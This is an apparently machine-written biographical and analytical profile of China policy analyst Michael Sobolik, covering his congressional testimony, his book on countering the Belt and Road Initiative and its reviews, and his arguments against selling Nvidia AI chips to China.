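# Michael Sobolik: career and work, from the US Senate to the Hudson Institute

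## Education, the Senate and the American Foreign Policy Council

Michael Sobolik is an American foreign policy analyst who works on US-China relations. He is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. From 2014 to 2019 he worked in the US Senate for Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas. In September 2019 he joined the American Foreign Policy Council (AFPC), a non-profit foreign policy institute in Washington founded in 1982. While there he testified before Congress, hosted a podcast and wrote a book, *Countering China's Great Game* (2024). He moved to Hudson afterwards.

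In the Senate, Sobolik was a legislative assistant, an aide who handles a set of policy subjects for one senator, drafts bills on them and advises the senator. The resulting work goes out under the senator's name. A think tank is a research organisation outside government that tries to influence policy, and its fellows are the researchers on its staff. They publish under their own names, brief congressional aides, testify at hearings and talk to the press. The more established fellows usually have the title "senior fellow".

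Sobolik's Hudson Institute staff biography, *Michael Sobolik*, lists his specialities as US-China relations and great power competition, or rivalry among the strongest states. It also mentions net assessments, which compare two rivals' long-run strengths and weaknesses, and competitive strategies, which target a rival's weak points so that it spends resources defending them. Much of his work concerns the Belt and Road Initiative (BRI), the programme China began in 2013 to finance and build infrastructure abroad. In an interview summarised in Hudson Institute's *Why China Matters So Much*, he warned that the BRI was becoming a global tool for influence and militarisation.

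### Education and the Senate

Sobolik has a bachelor of science in political science from Texas A&M University and a master of international affairs from its Bush School of Government and Public Service. *Michael Sobolik*, a biography from his former employer, the American Foreign Policy Council, describes his undergraduate subject as political philosophy and his graduate work as American grand strategy and US-China relations. In *Alumni Spotlight* (2020), an interview for his former school, Sobolik says his first degree was in political science and communication, so political philosophy was probably an emphasis within it.

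Sobolik credits a stay in China near the end of his undergraduate years with turning him towards foreign and defence policy. His biographies don't give the years of his degrees, but he probably finished his master's at the Bush School in 2013 or early 2014, since he recalls taking about ten months to find a job afterwards and was working in the Senate by 2014.

In its biography of Sobolik, Hudson Institute names Cruz as his employer in the Senate. The American Foreign Policy Council's biography does not name the senator, but it gives the dates and lists the subjects on which Sobolik drafted legislation: China, Russia, India, Taiwan, North Korea, Cambodia, strategic systems (chiefly long-range nuclear forces) and missile defence. Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas, has had Sobolik on his podcast, and the notes to Crenshaw's *The New Cold War* describe Sobolik as drafting legislation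 on these subjects for Cruz.

None of these accounts names a bill. Cruz sponsored a good deal of legislation on China in those years, but there is no published basis for crediting any of it to Sobolik. The list does show the range of his job. Two of its less obvious items, Cambodia and missile defence, came up again when Sobolik returned to Congress as a witness.

### Southeast Asia and American credibility

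At AFPC Sobolik ran the Indo-Pacific Security Program and edited the *Indo-Pacific Monitor*, an electronic bulletin on the region. His congressional testimony from September 2021 and May 2022 identifies him as a fellow. He was a senior fellow by March 2023, so he was most likely promoted between those last two dates. According to the council's later biography, however, he joined as a senior fellow in 2019.

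Sobolik testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Asia subcommittee on 28 September 2021, about six weeks after the Taliban took Kabul. The hearing was on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose ten members at the time traded heavily with China and, in many cases, looked to the United States for protection. His written statement, *Strengthening the U.S. Ties with Southeast Asia* (2021), argued that these governments hesitated to side with Washington partly because of geography, but also because they had learned from experience that the United States was "a fickle and unsteady ally".

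He offered three episodes as proof. ASEAN governments had long expected the United States to leave Vietnam, but the way it left in 1975 shocked them, and the Philippines and Thailand opened relations with Beijing. When the Asian financial crisis began in 1997, Washington declined to help Thailand, although it had rescued Mexico in 1994. It pledged $3 billion for Indonesia only once the crisis threatened to spread. Between September 2013 and June 2015, China built more than 2,000 acres of artificial land on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. The United States encouraged rival claimants to go to arbitration and raised the matter with Beijing, but the islands already existed by the time it stepped up naval patrols.

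Sobolik thought the United States had repeated this mistake in Afghanistan. He argued that because it had left in haste, it now depended on China to restrain the Taliban, which gave the Biden administration a reason to placate Beijing on other issues, including the South China Sea.

Some of his historical examples are stronger evidence than others. Malaysia, his first example of a country that hedged after Vietnam, recognised China in 1974, a year before Saigon fell, so the manner of the American exit cannot have caused it. In his written statement, he also claimed that China committed over $1 trillion to Southeast Asian economies during the financial crisis, which cannot be right because China's entire annual output was about that size. In his spoken remarks, he dropped the figure and said only that China had pledged support to Bangkok. His claim of dependence in the Afghanistan example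 rests mainly on the Chinese foreign ministry's account of one telephone call, in which Secretary of State Antony Blinken hoped that China would play an important role there, and on similar remarks by Blinken's deputy. The South China Sea episode is the best documented of the four and the most relevant to what ASEAN members feared in 2021.

Sobolik made four recommendations. American diplomats should admit past failures, and presidents should attend ASEAN summits. Washington should also consult ASEAN about two newer groupings that some members distrusted: the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) and AUKUS, the submarine pact with Australia and Britain. The fourth recommendation, much tougher than the others, was to penalize Cambodia for its alignment with China. China had used its closeness to Cambodia to keep the South China Sea out of ASEAN's joint statements, which require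 consensus. Sobolik suggested revoking Cambodia's trade preferences, imposing sanctions on more Cambodian entities and making it difficult for the Chinese navy to operate from the base at Ream. He did not discuss the obvious risk that such pressure might push Cambodia closer to China.

Members of the subcommittee pressed him for specifics, according to the official transcript, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Strengthening the U.S. Ties with Southeast Asia* (2022). To help the Philippines against Chinese harassment at sea, he proposed speeding up a 2014 agreement that lets American troops rotate through Philippine bases. He also suggested sending the US Coast Guard into the South China Sea, arguing that meeting China's coast guard with another coast guard would deter it with less risk of escalation. After the coup in Burma, he wanted faster and tougher sanctions to cut the generals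 off from their dollar accounts. Asked how Southeast Asian countries would feel about making parts for assembly in Latin America, he said he had not spent much time on the question and offered to reply later.

Sobolik's list of three episodes omitted the decision under President Trump to abandon the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement the United States had negotiated. Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, called that decision the gravest recent blow to American standing in the region. David Shear, a former ambassador to Vietnam and a fellow witness, called it a blunder. Sobolik agreed, saying that it had sent a "sad message" to allies and that China had had some success in exploiting it. When Young Kim, a California Republican, asked whether the United States should join the successor agreement, he said there was ample strategic reason to revisit the decision, but repeated that he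 was not an economist. The concession strengthens his general case about credibility, but it also suggests that he had chosen the three episodes selectively. A month later he restated the case for a wider readership in an article, *America Has a Credibility Problem in Southeast Asia* (2021).

### The Pacific compacts

Sobolik next appeared before the House Natural Resources Committee, on 18 May 2022. The formal subject was the annual budget of the Office of Insular Affairs, the part of the Interior Department that deals with US island territories and three independent Pacific countries: Palau, the Federated States of Micronesia and the Marshall Islands. In *Fiscal Year 2023 Budget Request* (2022), Sobolik discussed the office's clean energy plans briefly and spent most of his statement on those three countries.

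They are known together as the Freely Associated States, after their Compacts of Free Association with the United States. Under the compacts, the United States must defend them as if they were its own territory, and it provides aid and federal services such as the post and weather forecasting. In return, it gets military rights. The three countries are sovereign and run their own foreign policies, but they defer to Washington on defence.

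The Freely Associated States have military value because of their location. American planners think of the western Pacific as a series of island chains that hem in the Chinese navy. The first runs through Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. The Freely Associated States lie behind it, across the route from Hawaii to Guam, where the United States keeps bombers and attack submarines. Sobolik quoted Derek Grossman, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, who had called them "tantamount to a power projection superhighway". If they were friendly to China, it would be harder for American forces to reach East Asia and easier for Chinese forces to reach the open ocean.

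Kwajalein Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, is home to the Reagan Test Site. It is 4,200 miles west of Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, far enough away for testing long-range missiles. The Pentagon uses the atoll to check the accuracy of its Minuteman III nuclear missiles and to test interceptors meant to stop incoming warheads. The atoll is also well placed for tracking objects in orbit because it is near the equator, and a radar there can detect debris as small as a marble.

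Sobolik ranked two legal powers above any single base. "Strategic denial" allows the United States to keep foreign militaries, including Chinese warships, out of the islands and their territorial waters. The "defense veto" allows it to bar the island governments from actions it considers incompatible with its duty to defend them, such as agreeing to host a Chinese installation.

Washington had not always valued these rights. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that Micronesia and the Marshall Islands played no role in US strategy for the region, and that the Pentagon regarded the compact terms as obligations. In a 2019 strategy document, the Pentagon singled out access to the compact states as something to build on. Sobolik attributed the change to the growth of the Chinese military, which is plausible, since the legal rights were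 much the same.

He worried about the economic aid in the compacts, which was due to run out in 2023 for Micronesia and the Marshall Islands and in 2024 for Palau. Talks on renewing it were slow, and he told the committee that a lapse would be "an open door for China" to make counteroffers. He could point to China's trade with Pacific island nations, which had quadrupled between 2007 and 2017, and to the Solomon Islands and Kiribati, which had dropped diplomatic relations with Taiwan in favour of Beijing in 2019. The Solomons had also recently reached an agreement that would give the Chinese navy access to their ports.

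A lapse would at first have done less harm to the United States' military position than the testimony might suggest. Colonel Albert Short, who had been chief negotiator in an earlier round with Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, told Congress on another occasion that American defence rights exist even outside the compacts. The Puerto Rico Report's *The FAS, the United States and China*, which covered that hearing, reported that military authority was set to continue while the economic assistance was up for renegotiation. An end to aid in 2023 would not have let Chinese ships into Micronesian harbours in 2024. Sobolik described a slower, political danger, that governments which felt cheated and took Chinese money would become less willing partners in arrangements that depend on local goodwill.

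That is why he wrote so much about nuclear waste. American forces set off 67 nuclear explosions in the Marshall Islands by 1958, and hundreds of islanders lost their homes. In the 1970s the United States put 3.1 million cubic feet of waste into a bomb crater and covered it with a concrete dome. The Marshallese government feared the waste would contaminate groundwater and wanted to discuss it in the compact talks, but the Biden administration refused, saying a settlement in the 1980s had closed the matter. Sobolik argued that an article of the 1983 agreement let the two sides revise their cooperation on nuclear matters without reopening the old claims, and he urged the administration to negotiate in good faith. He said the United States owed the islanders a moral debt and that refusing to discuss it would give China an opening.

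Congress renewed the agreements in 2024. The renewal extended the Federated States of Micronesia's partnership with the United States for another 20 years, according to the Micronesian government's *Ambassador Soram Testifying Before the House Natural Resources Subcommittee* (2026).

### TikTok and the podcast

On 1 March 2023, Sobolik's programme at AFPC held a closed-door briefing on TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, for roughly 80 congressional staff from both parties. Sobolik moderated the briefing, which the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party helped to arrange. He has also testified before the committee.

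The American Foreign Policy Council's *AFPC Capitol Hill Briefing* (2023) summarizes what the staff heard. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, who had worked in intelligence, called TikTok an ideal tool for a foreign intelligence service that wanted to influence American politics. Monika Richter, an AFPC fellow, described it as part of a worldwide Chinese effort to control what people say about the Communist Party and its leader, Xi Jinping. Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, then described Congress's options. It could force ByteDance to sell TikTok to an American buyer, which might remove the Chinese influence but would be complicated and slow. Or it could ban the app, over the objections of progressives and libertarians who considered a ban a violation of free speech. Carr answered that a ban would apply to a platform, not to speech.

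All three speakers regarded TikTok as a threat, so the aides heard the constitutional objection only from a speaker who was rebutting it. Sobolik covered the legal questions at greater length the following month on *Great Power Podcast*, the AFPC show he hosted, where he interviewed legal commentator Sarah Isgur about the arguments TikTok might raise in court.

The podcast began in late 2021 or early 2022. Sobolik's biography for the September 2021 hearing does not list it, and a newsletter of the political magazine *The Dispatch* had mentioned it by 13 May 2022, according to a notice from the American Foreign Policy Council (2022). In most episodes Sobolik interviewed one guest, usually an official, a journalist or another think-tank researcher, about some aspect of great power competition. An episode list for Great Power Podcast has two dozen entries between January 2023 and October 2024,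 a little more than one a month.

Sobolik continued his other work in several episodes of the American Foreign Policy Council's *Great Power Podcast*. On 2 March 2024, with the Pacific compacts still awaiting a vote, he talked to Cleo Paskal of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies about how deadlock in Washington could block them, in an episode titled "How Congress Could Lose the Pacific to China". Later that month Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee, came on to discuss his bill on TikTok. In August 2023 Sobolik interviewed Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, about export controls, the government rules that forbid or license sales of certain goods and technology abroad. Export controls later became a main subject of his work at Hudson.

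He recorded one episode alone, at the end of 2023, to review the year's China policy on the Chinese spy balloon, Taiwan and TikTok. He concluded that Washington talked about competing with Beijing but "continues to pull its punches". One reviewer on Apple's podcast service complained of a "highly partisan political show". The guest list gives the complaint some support, since the three members of Congress who took part in those two years were all Republicans. But Sobolik also hosted Alexander Ward, a reporter who had written a book on President Biden's foreign policy, and he accused Washington in general of timidity towards China.

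The latest episode listed is an interview with Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, from 22 October 2024. Some pages, including the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Michael Sobolik*, still use the wording of Sobolik's old AFPC biography and introduce him as the host. His Hudson Institute biography does not mention the show, which probably ended, at least with him as host, when he changed employers.

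## Countering China's Great Game: the argument and its critics

The Naval Institute Press published Sobolik's *Countering China's Great Game* in April 2024, while he was still at AFPC. The book is short, with about 160 pages of text, and he wrote it mainly for American policymakers. The title alludes to the nineteenth-century "great game", in which Britain and Russia manoeuvred for control of Central Asia. Sobolik thinks the United States is in a new cold war with the Chinese Communist Party and is losing because officials in Washington react to Beijing's moves and seldom force it to respond to theirs.

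### From imperial history to the Belt and Road

Sobolik blames a "triumphalist hangover" from the first Cold War. Western governments assumed that trade would draw China into the existing international order, and Western companies invested heavily in its rise. Sempa writes in *Defeating China's 'Great Game' in Cold War II*, a review for *The American Spectator*, that Sobolik saw the same hangover in the Biden administration's attempt to engage and compete with Beijing at once.

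Sobolik also criticised China hawks, many of whom want the United States to offer poor countries rival loans and projects. As Mark Melton explained in the Washington Examiner's *U.S.-China relations* (2024), he regards that as another form of defence, and a losing one, because Beijing will spend more extravagantly than Washington can.

Sobolik then argues that China has had an expansionist "strategic culture" since the Qin dynasty united the country in 221 BC. Its rulers thought of China as *zhongguo*, the Middle Kingdom, with a claim to *tianxia*, "all under heaven". They expected their neighbours to pay tribute, coerced those who refused, and sometimes overextended themselves. Sobolik sees the Communist Party as the latest dynasty in this line. He disagrees with Henry Kissinger, who once described China as a satisfied empire with limited territorial ambitions, and with Elon Musk, who has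 said that it is not acquisitive.

The history matters to Sobolik's argument because, if expansion is a permanent feature of Chinese statecraft, Washington gains little by waiting for a friendlier leader or bargaining with Xi Jinping. But two thousand years of history can't explain much about a programme that began in 2013, and Sobolik's policy proposals would be no more or less effective if Xi's ambitions were entirely new.

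Sobolik considers the BRI the modern version of the tribute system, meant to turn the world's economy, and then its politics, away from the United States and towards China. Roughly 150 of the world's 195 countries have signed BRI memoranda. Several Southeast Asian governments received BRI money, and ASEAN stopped offering much resistance to China's island-building in the South China Sea. When 22 countries condemned China's treatment of the Uyghurs at the United Nations in 2019, 50 others signed a reply praising it, and most of them stood to gain from BRI projects. On this view, Xi will keep the programme going even if it loses billions, because he is buying influence.

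At a hearing on the BRI on 16 May 2024, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard a different account from Brad Parks, who runs AidData, a university research lab that tracks Chinese lending. According to the transcript, the committee's *All Roads Lead to Beijing?* (2024), Parks described the BRI as an effort to win business for Chinese companies and to solve economic problems inside China. Sobolik was not one of the three witnesses who appeared in person, but he contributed a written statement, which the American Foreign Policy Council lists as "submitted to" the committee.

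Parks had good evidence for the commercial side. About 80% of China's overseas lending was supporting countries in financial distress, and Beijing was acting like a worried creditor by taking dollars and euros out of borrowers' collateral accounts and lending more often alongside Western banks that vet projects strictly. A government that cared only about influence would not take these steps. But Parks also reported that about two-thirds of Chinese aid and credit went to "toss-up" countries, where neither Beijing nor Washington had a decisive lead, which fits Sobolik's account well. Sobolik's statement that the BRI "is not an economic venture" is too strong, but his strategy only requires that Xi value the programme for political reasons too.

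### The bomber precedent

Sobolik's alternative to outspending China is a competitive strategy that would force Beijing to spend more on defending itself. His model comes from the 1980s, when the Pentagon bought more B-1 bombers than it otherwise would have because American planners suspected that Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of bombers. Moscow responded by developing new fighters and missiles to defend its airspace, which left less money for weapons to attack the United States.

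The example is less clear-cut than it sounds. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on air defence since the 1950s, long before the B-1 existed, and its nuclear stockpile kept growing until about 1986. The bombers may have added to the burden, but it is hard to say by how much. They also did no direct harm to the Soviet economy. Sobolik wants to damage China's trade and its government systems in peacetime, which would give Beijing more reason to retaliate than Moscow had.

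He identifies imperial overstretch as the BRI's core weakness and looks for places where projects abroad depend on the party's control at home. He settles on Xinjiang, the western region where China has interned and repressed the Uyghurs, and the Great Firewall, which censors China's internet.

### The Xinjiang sanction

The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *U.S. Sanctions Tracker* lists 117 punitive sanctions that the United States had imposed over Xinjiang by March 2024, all on named companies, officials and agencies. Since June 2022 Washington has also banned imports made with Uyghur forced labour. In his statement to the Select Committee, *All Roads Leading to Beijing?* (2024), Sobolik argued that these measures fail to address the purpose of the repression. Even if the United States enforced the import ban perfectly, trains would still cross Xinjiang and the BRI projects connected to the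 region would still operate.

His remedy is a new legal label, "jurisdiction of primary humanitarian concern", which he modelled on Section 311 of the Patriot Act. Section 311 lets the Treasury name a foreign bank or country as a money-laundering concern and then restrict its access to American banks.

This is a severe punishment because dollar payments between foreign banks usually pass through American banks. When a bank in Kazakhstan pays a Chinese bank in dollars, for example, the money usually moves between accounts that the two banks, or banks acting for them, hold at American banks. A foreign bank that loses its American account can no longer make ordinary dollar payments, and other banks start to avoid it for fear of losing their own accounts. In 2005 the Treasury used Section 311 against Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau that handled North Korean money. Depositors rushed to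 withdraw their savings, the local authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean funds, and banks elsewhere cut their ties with Pyongyang.

Sobolik would have American banks refuse services to any entity "facilitating or benefiting from" commerce in the designated region. The rule would cover goods that merely pass through Xinjiang as well as goods made there. It would also affect trade priced in other currencies, because a German bank that handles a rail company's euros would not want to lose its account in New York. Sobolik acknowledges that China hopes to move more of its trade into its own currency, but points out that its BRI partners would still need dollars.

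Sobolik compares the measure to laws against "blood diamonds" and says it is not meant to punish legitimate commerce. The comparison is weak because those laws target diamonds whose sale pays for a war, while a container of laptops from Chongqing may have no connection with Uyghur labour except that its train crosses Xinjiang. He replies, in effect, that crossing Xinjiang is enough of a connection, because the party represses the Uyghurs to secure the route.

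He has some evidence for this. Xi announced the overland part of the BRI in Kazakhstan, which borders Xinjiang, and in 2022 he called Xinjiang a "hub" while praising the crackdown there. This shows how much the region matters to the BRI, but not that the BRI caused the repression, since the party had long feared separatism and terrorism in Xinjiang, as Sobolik himself says. In one sentence he writes cautiously that the party "seems to view" pacification as necessary, but in another he says geopolitics is the reason for the whole campaign.

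Sobolik (2020) had already proposed nearly the same sanction, under nearly the same name, in *Primary Jurisdiction of Humanitarian Concern*, an AFPC memorandum. He hoped then that it would compel the party to end the oppression, or at least make it much more expensive. By 2024 he was presenting it chiefly as a way to "strike a blow against the BRI". The two aims conflict if China ever offers to close the camps in return for relief, because accepting would help the Uyghurs but remove a sanction meant to cripple the BRI.

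Other specialists also want to go beyond banning goods. *Making Xinjiang Sanctions Work*, a University of Nottingham study, recommends sanctions on entities, a larger coalition of countries, and lower compliance costs for business. Sobolik's plan relies on American power over the dollar and could work without allies, but it would impose enormous compliance costs on allied companies.

### Half of the Belt and Road?

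Sobolik told the committee that the sanction could cut off "half of the BRI in Eurasia" from dollar banking. The figure seems to come from counting routes, since three of China's six planned overland corridors cross Xinjiang. One runs to Pakistan, one through Kazakhstan to Europe, and one through Central Asia and the Middle East to the Balkans.

Counting routes gives a route that is only planned the same weight as a busy railway, and it leaves out sea routes. In 2020 Sobolik applied the figure only to the Silk Road Economic Belt, the overland part of the BRI. In 2024 he applied it to the whole BRI in Eurasia, which includes ports from Sri Lanka to Greece, but he still supported it with the same three of six routes.

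Freight figures, however, suggest that even if the sanction stopped every train on the main rail route between China and the European Union, at least nine-tenths of their trade would be unaffected. That trade came to $828.1 billion in 2025, according to ERAI's *Rail container transportation in the Eurasian space in 2025* (2026), an industry report. Trains on the route carried the equivalent of 311,200 twenty-foot containers that year, 18.2% less than in 2024. Most of the remaining trade went by ship. Van der Laan (2025), in *Data of the week*, put the rail corridor through Belarus at 3.7% of EU-China trade and cited Chinese media that gave overland trade a share of 7%.

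Much of the freight could also move to ships. In December 2025, sending a forty-foot container by rail between China and Europe cost $5,600 to $6,600, compared with $2,150 to $2,600 by sea from Shanghai to Rotterdam. Shippers pay more for rail mainly because it is faster. In September 2025, Poland closed its border with Belarus, and trains on the corridor largely stopped until late in the month. Van der Laan judged that even a long closure would have been "not exactly catastrophic" for the EU, because shipping lines had room for the cargo.

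In one respect Sobolik's figure is too low. ERAI reports that 88.1% of rail containers between China and the EU travel through Kazakhstan, Russia and Belarus, and most of the rest go through Kazakhstan and across the Caspian Sea. China's border with Kazakhstan lies entirely in Xinjiang. ERAI's percentages seem to leave out trains that go through Mongolia or enter Russia directly, so the true share is uncertain, but well over half of the rail trade with Europe probably crosses Xinjiang. The sanction would therefore affect most of that trade, though the trade itself is small.

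The sanction would hit Central Asia harder. Chinese rail traffic with the region grew by 27.7% in 2025, to the equivalent of 1.13 million twenty-foot containers, according to Upply's *China-EU rail freight volumes fell again in 2025* (2026). That is more than three times the traffic with the EU, and these countries have no ocean ports to use instead. In his 2020 memorandum, Sobolik cited World Bank projections that BRI transport links might eventually raise Kyrgyzstan's output by 22% to 32% and Tajikistan's by 28% to 31%. He listed such gains to explain why China's neighbours defend its conduct in Xinjiang, and he hoped the sanction would break up that support. But it would do so by harming some of Asia's poorest countries over a policy they don't control.

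In the memorandum, Sobolik also addressed an obvious way around the sanction, a rail route to Europe through Mongolia and Russia. He thought China would not want to rely on it, partly because it would give Moscow too much power over the BRI. He left this discussion out of the 2024 statement. The argument now looks weak, since the main route through Xinjiang also crosses Russia.

Sobolik's strategic case is better than his arithmetic. China values overland routes partly because they avoid the Strait of Malacca, which the US Navy patrols, and in a war a railway through Kazakhstan might matter far more than its share of peacetime trade. A sanction that pushed freight back onto ships would leave China a little more exposed to the US Navy, but this gain would be modest compared with the blow to the BRI's roots that he promised the committee.

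### The Great Firewall

Sobolik's second proposal starts from the party's fear of its own people. In 2013, five months before Xi launched the BRI, party leaders circulated a memo called Document No. 9. It warned officials against criticism of the party's history and against foreign ideas such as constitutional democracy and Western journalism. It also demanded control of opinion online. China now sells censorship and surveillance technology abroad as part of the Digital Silk Road, the BRI's telecommunications arm. Sobolik concludes that a weaker firewall would embarrass the party at home and make its technology less attractive to other authoritarian governments.

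The United States already broadcasts in Mandarin and funds tools that help Chinese users get around the censors. Sobolik supports both but objects that they leave the risk with ordinary people, whom the police may punish for using them. He wants Washington to act against the censorship system itself, through cyber operations that would make it costlier to run and less effective, leaving the party's programmers to deal with the failures. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, gave him some encouragement, telling him on his podcast that the firewall was like "a series of bricks" that people could dismantle.

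The proposal follows the bomber precedent more closely than the Xinjiang sanction does, since it tries to make Beijing spend more on defence, but it is also much vaguer. Sobolik warns that tampering with private Chinese apps is very different from hacking the ministry that oversees the firewall, and that officials must choose targets with care, but he doesn't say where the limit should be. Nor does he estimate what the operations would cost China. He justifies them by citing Chinese hacking, including the 2014 theft of American government personnel records. Disrupting another government's systems is a more serious step than that theft, which was espionage, something states commonly practise and tolerate.

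### The risk of escalation

The most substantial criticism of the book comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Review of "Countering China's Great Game"*. The reviewer doubted that anyone could predict how Xi would respond if Washington disrupted China's land trade with Europe. Beijing might stop working with the United States on climate change, the fentanyl trade and the spread of AI, and it had already suspended talks on nuclear arms control. It might also put more military pressure on American allies in Asia. With the two governments barely talking, an accident at sea or in the air would be harder to contain. If the United States used its strongest economic weapons early, it would have fewer left for a later crisis.

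Sobolik had expected the objection, writing in his statement that some readers would "balk at such brinksmanship". He agreed that mindless hawkishness is as imprudent as appeasement. But he did not think a democracy should make allowances for the party's "pathologies", which he called "strategic codependency". He said that only the Chinese people could change China politically, and that the United States should aim to distract Beijing and slow its rise.

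The reviewer found this "compelling in principle", but had asked what China would do next, not whether the United States is entitled to put pressure on it. Sobolik's own premises make that question more pressing. He chose the firewall because the party fears losing control of its people more than anything else, so it would presumably defend that control hardest. China has punished other countries for much less. In *Countering China's Great Game*, a review for the Australian Naval Institute, Coyle recalled the trade sanctions Beijing imposed on Australia after Australian officials made clumsy remarks about responsibility for Covid.

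The likely loss of cooperation is harder to weigh. It is a strong objection to Sobolik's argument if joint work on fentanyl or AI was producing results, but a much weaker one if China was mainly using the talks to delay American action, as he suspects. The reviewer showed how important these issues are but offered little evidence that cooperation was working.

The Council on Foreign Relations reviewer also complained that Sobolik argued against weak versions of opposing views, simplified the case for bringing China into international institutions, and gave the Biden administration too little credit for its measures against Chinese economic abuses. The reviewer thought Musk a poor choice of opponent on Chinese imperial history, which is fair, although Sobolik argued against Kissinger too. The reviewer nevertheless praised the book's treatment of Xinjiang and its warning that the BRI could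 still damage the international order, and recommended the book to both hawks and doves.

### Other reviews and later influence

Most of the other reviews were favourable, and several came from people or publications close to Sobolik. Melton, who called the book "an excellent handbook" in the *Washington Examiner*, was managing editor at the Hudson Institute, which the newspaper disclosed. Sobolik had not yet moved to Hudson, but both men worked in the small community of Washington think tanks. *Providence*, a magazine on Christianity and foreign policy where Sobolik is a contributing editor, praised the book's "clarity of vision". The magazine's publisher, the Institute on Religion and Democracy, hosted him on 1 May 2024 to discuss the book, and Stewart (2024) posted the video.

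The publisher's endorsements include one from Mike Gallagher, who chaired the Select Committee and appeared on Sobolik's podcast. Aaron Friedberg, a scholar of US-China rivalry, recommended the book because Sobolik, unlike many writers on the BRI, also explains the BRI's weaknesses and how to exploit them. Sempa compared Sobolik's account of Chinese strategic culture to George Kennan's 1947 article on the sources of Soviet conduct. Kennan recommended patient containment, though, while Sobolik wants to go on the attack.

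Coyle, writing from outside Washington, also reviewed the book favourably, but from the perspective of a citizen of a country that China had already punished. He thought middle powers such as Australia could join the campaign only in a measured way, suited to their own strengths. No academic journal appears to have reviewed the book, so specialists in Chinese history and sanctions have not tested its claims in print.

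Neither proposal seems to have become American policy. At the May 2024 hearing, committee members and witnesses mostly discussed the kind of response Sobolik considers inadequate. Daniel Runde of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told them that "we can't fight something with nothing" and called for more American infrastructure finance. He also said that the main US agency for such investment had committed about $9 billion in the previous year, compared with roughly $90 billion for the BRI, which helps Sobolik's case. The phrase "jurisdiction of primary humanitarian concern" rarely appears outside AFPC's own publications. The firewall proposal is harder to assess, since any American operation against the firewall would probably be secret.

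## The Hudson Institute and the dispute over AI chips for China

Sobolik moved to the Hudson Institute in the winter of 2024–25. He had spoken there as a visiting author in April 2024, when his book came out, and in October he was still recording his podcast for AFPC. On 28 January 2025 he moderated a Hudson event on human rights in China, a job think tanks usually give to their own staff. By April 2025 Hudson listed him as a senior fellow.

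Hudson still called him a senior fellow in September 2026 but had changed his title to nonresident senior fellow by November. The new title usually means an outside affiliate who does not work at the institute full-time. His biography lists no other employer. He is also a contributing writer at *The Dispatch*, a contributing editor at *Providence* and a member of the advisory board of the Vandenberg Coalition, a foreign policy group.

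Since the move he has written a great deal about technology, and especially about whether American companies should sell AI chips to China.

### The H20 and the H200

AI developers need large numbers of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. US export controls limit which of these chips companies can sell to China. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the limits, but in April 2025 the Trump administration moved to ban its sale to China. It reversed that decision in July in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump approved the more powerful H200 for a 25% share, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. A January 2026 rule lets officials grant H200 licences case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to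 one million chips. Semafor reported that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 13 May 2026, and no later sales figure has been found.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has led the campaign for sales to China. He argues that they spread American technology and so strengthen the United States politically and economically, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang should put the nation first*, which disagreed with him. Semafor reported that other supporters say Chinese companies with access to Nvidia chips will stay "hooked" on them and put less effort into building their own.

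Sobolik answered this argument in the summer of 2025, after *Don't Surrender China's AI Market* (Ginn, 2025) defended Huang's dealings with China. His reply in The Wall Street Journal, *Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling*, pointed to American makers of telecommunications equipment, cranes, self-driving cars and semiconductors that have accused Chinese firms of stealing their technology and selling it abroad below the market price. In Sobolik's view, decades of such trade left America dependent on China. This history is a fair warning, but it applies less well to AI chips than to cranes, because a Chinese company that takes an H20 apart still lacks the machines to make one.

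Sobolik made his fullest case against the sales in *America Hands China an AI Advantage*, published in The Dispatch in August 2025. On 23 July the administration had published an AI strategy that called for stronger export controls, and less than three weeks later Trump confirmed the H20 deal. Sobolik wrote that the government now had a financial stake in selling defence technology to its main adversary, and that "there are no fact-based national security arguments for selling AI chips to China". He then addressed three of Huang's claims.

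Huang had told Trump that export controls had failed. Sobolik quoted the chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, who said that the company's problem was the chip bans and had never been money. An executive at the technology company Tencent had made a similar complaint in April 2025. These statements are good evidence against Huang's claim, since companies rarely admit their weaknesses.

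Huang had also called the H20 obsolete. Sobolik replied that it was Nvidia's most powerful chip for inference, the work a trained model does when it answers questions, and that it outclassed the H100, which Washington had banned from China. He was half right, because the H20 has faster memory than the H100, which helps with some kinds of inference. But it has only about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power and is much worse for training models. Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips were already better than the H20 at both inference and training.

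Huang had also said that China's military did not need American chips. Sobolik and a group of former officials and security specialists wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that they expected the Chinese military to use the H20, regardless of who bought it. Days later, news broke that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had made several procurement requests for the H20 and other Nvidia hardware. The requests undercut Huang's reassurance because they show that the PLA wanted the chips, but they do not show how many it obtained or how much it needed them. The uses Sobolik feared included missile defence, armed drones and online propaganda.

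Beijing's behaviour complicates his case. When Chinese officials raised security concerns about the H20, Sobolik suspected that they were trying to get better chips. China's internet regulator soon banned companies from buying the H20, according to Saari, a fellow at the AI Now Institute. Trump's approval of the H200 in December seemed to support Sobolik's suspicion. But Beijing signalled that it might limit purchases of the H200 too, and administration officials took this as a sign that the party thought imports would weaken China's chip industry. If American chips helped China as much as Sobolik says, it is odd that Beijing would turn them away. Perhaps Chinese AI companies want the chips, while the party cares more about self-sufficiency.

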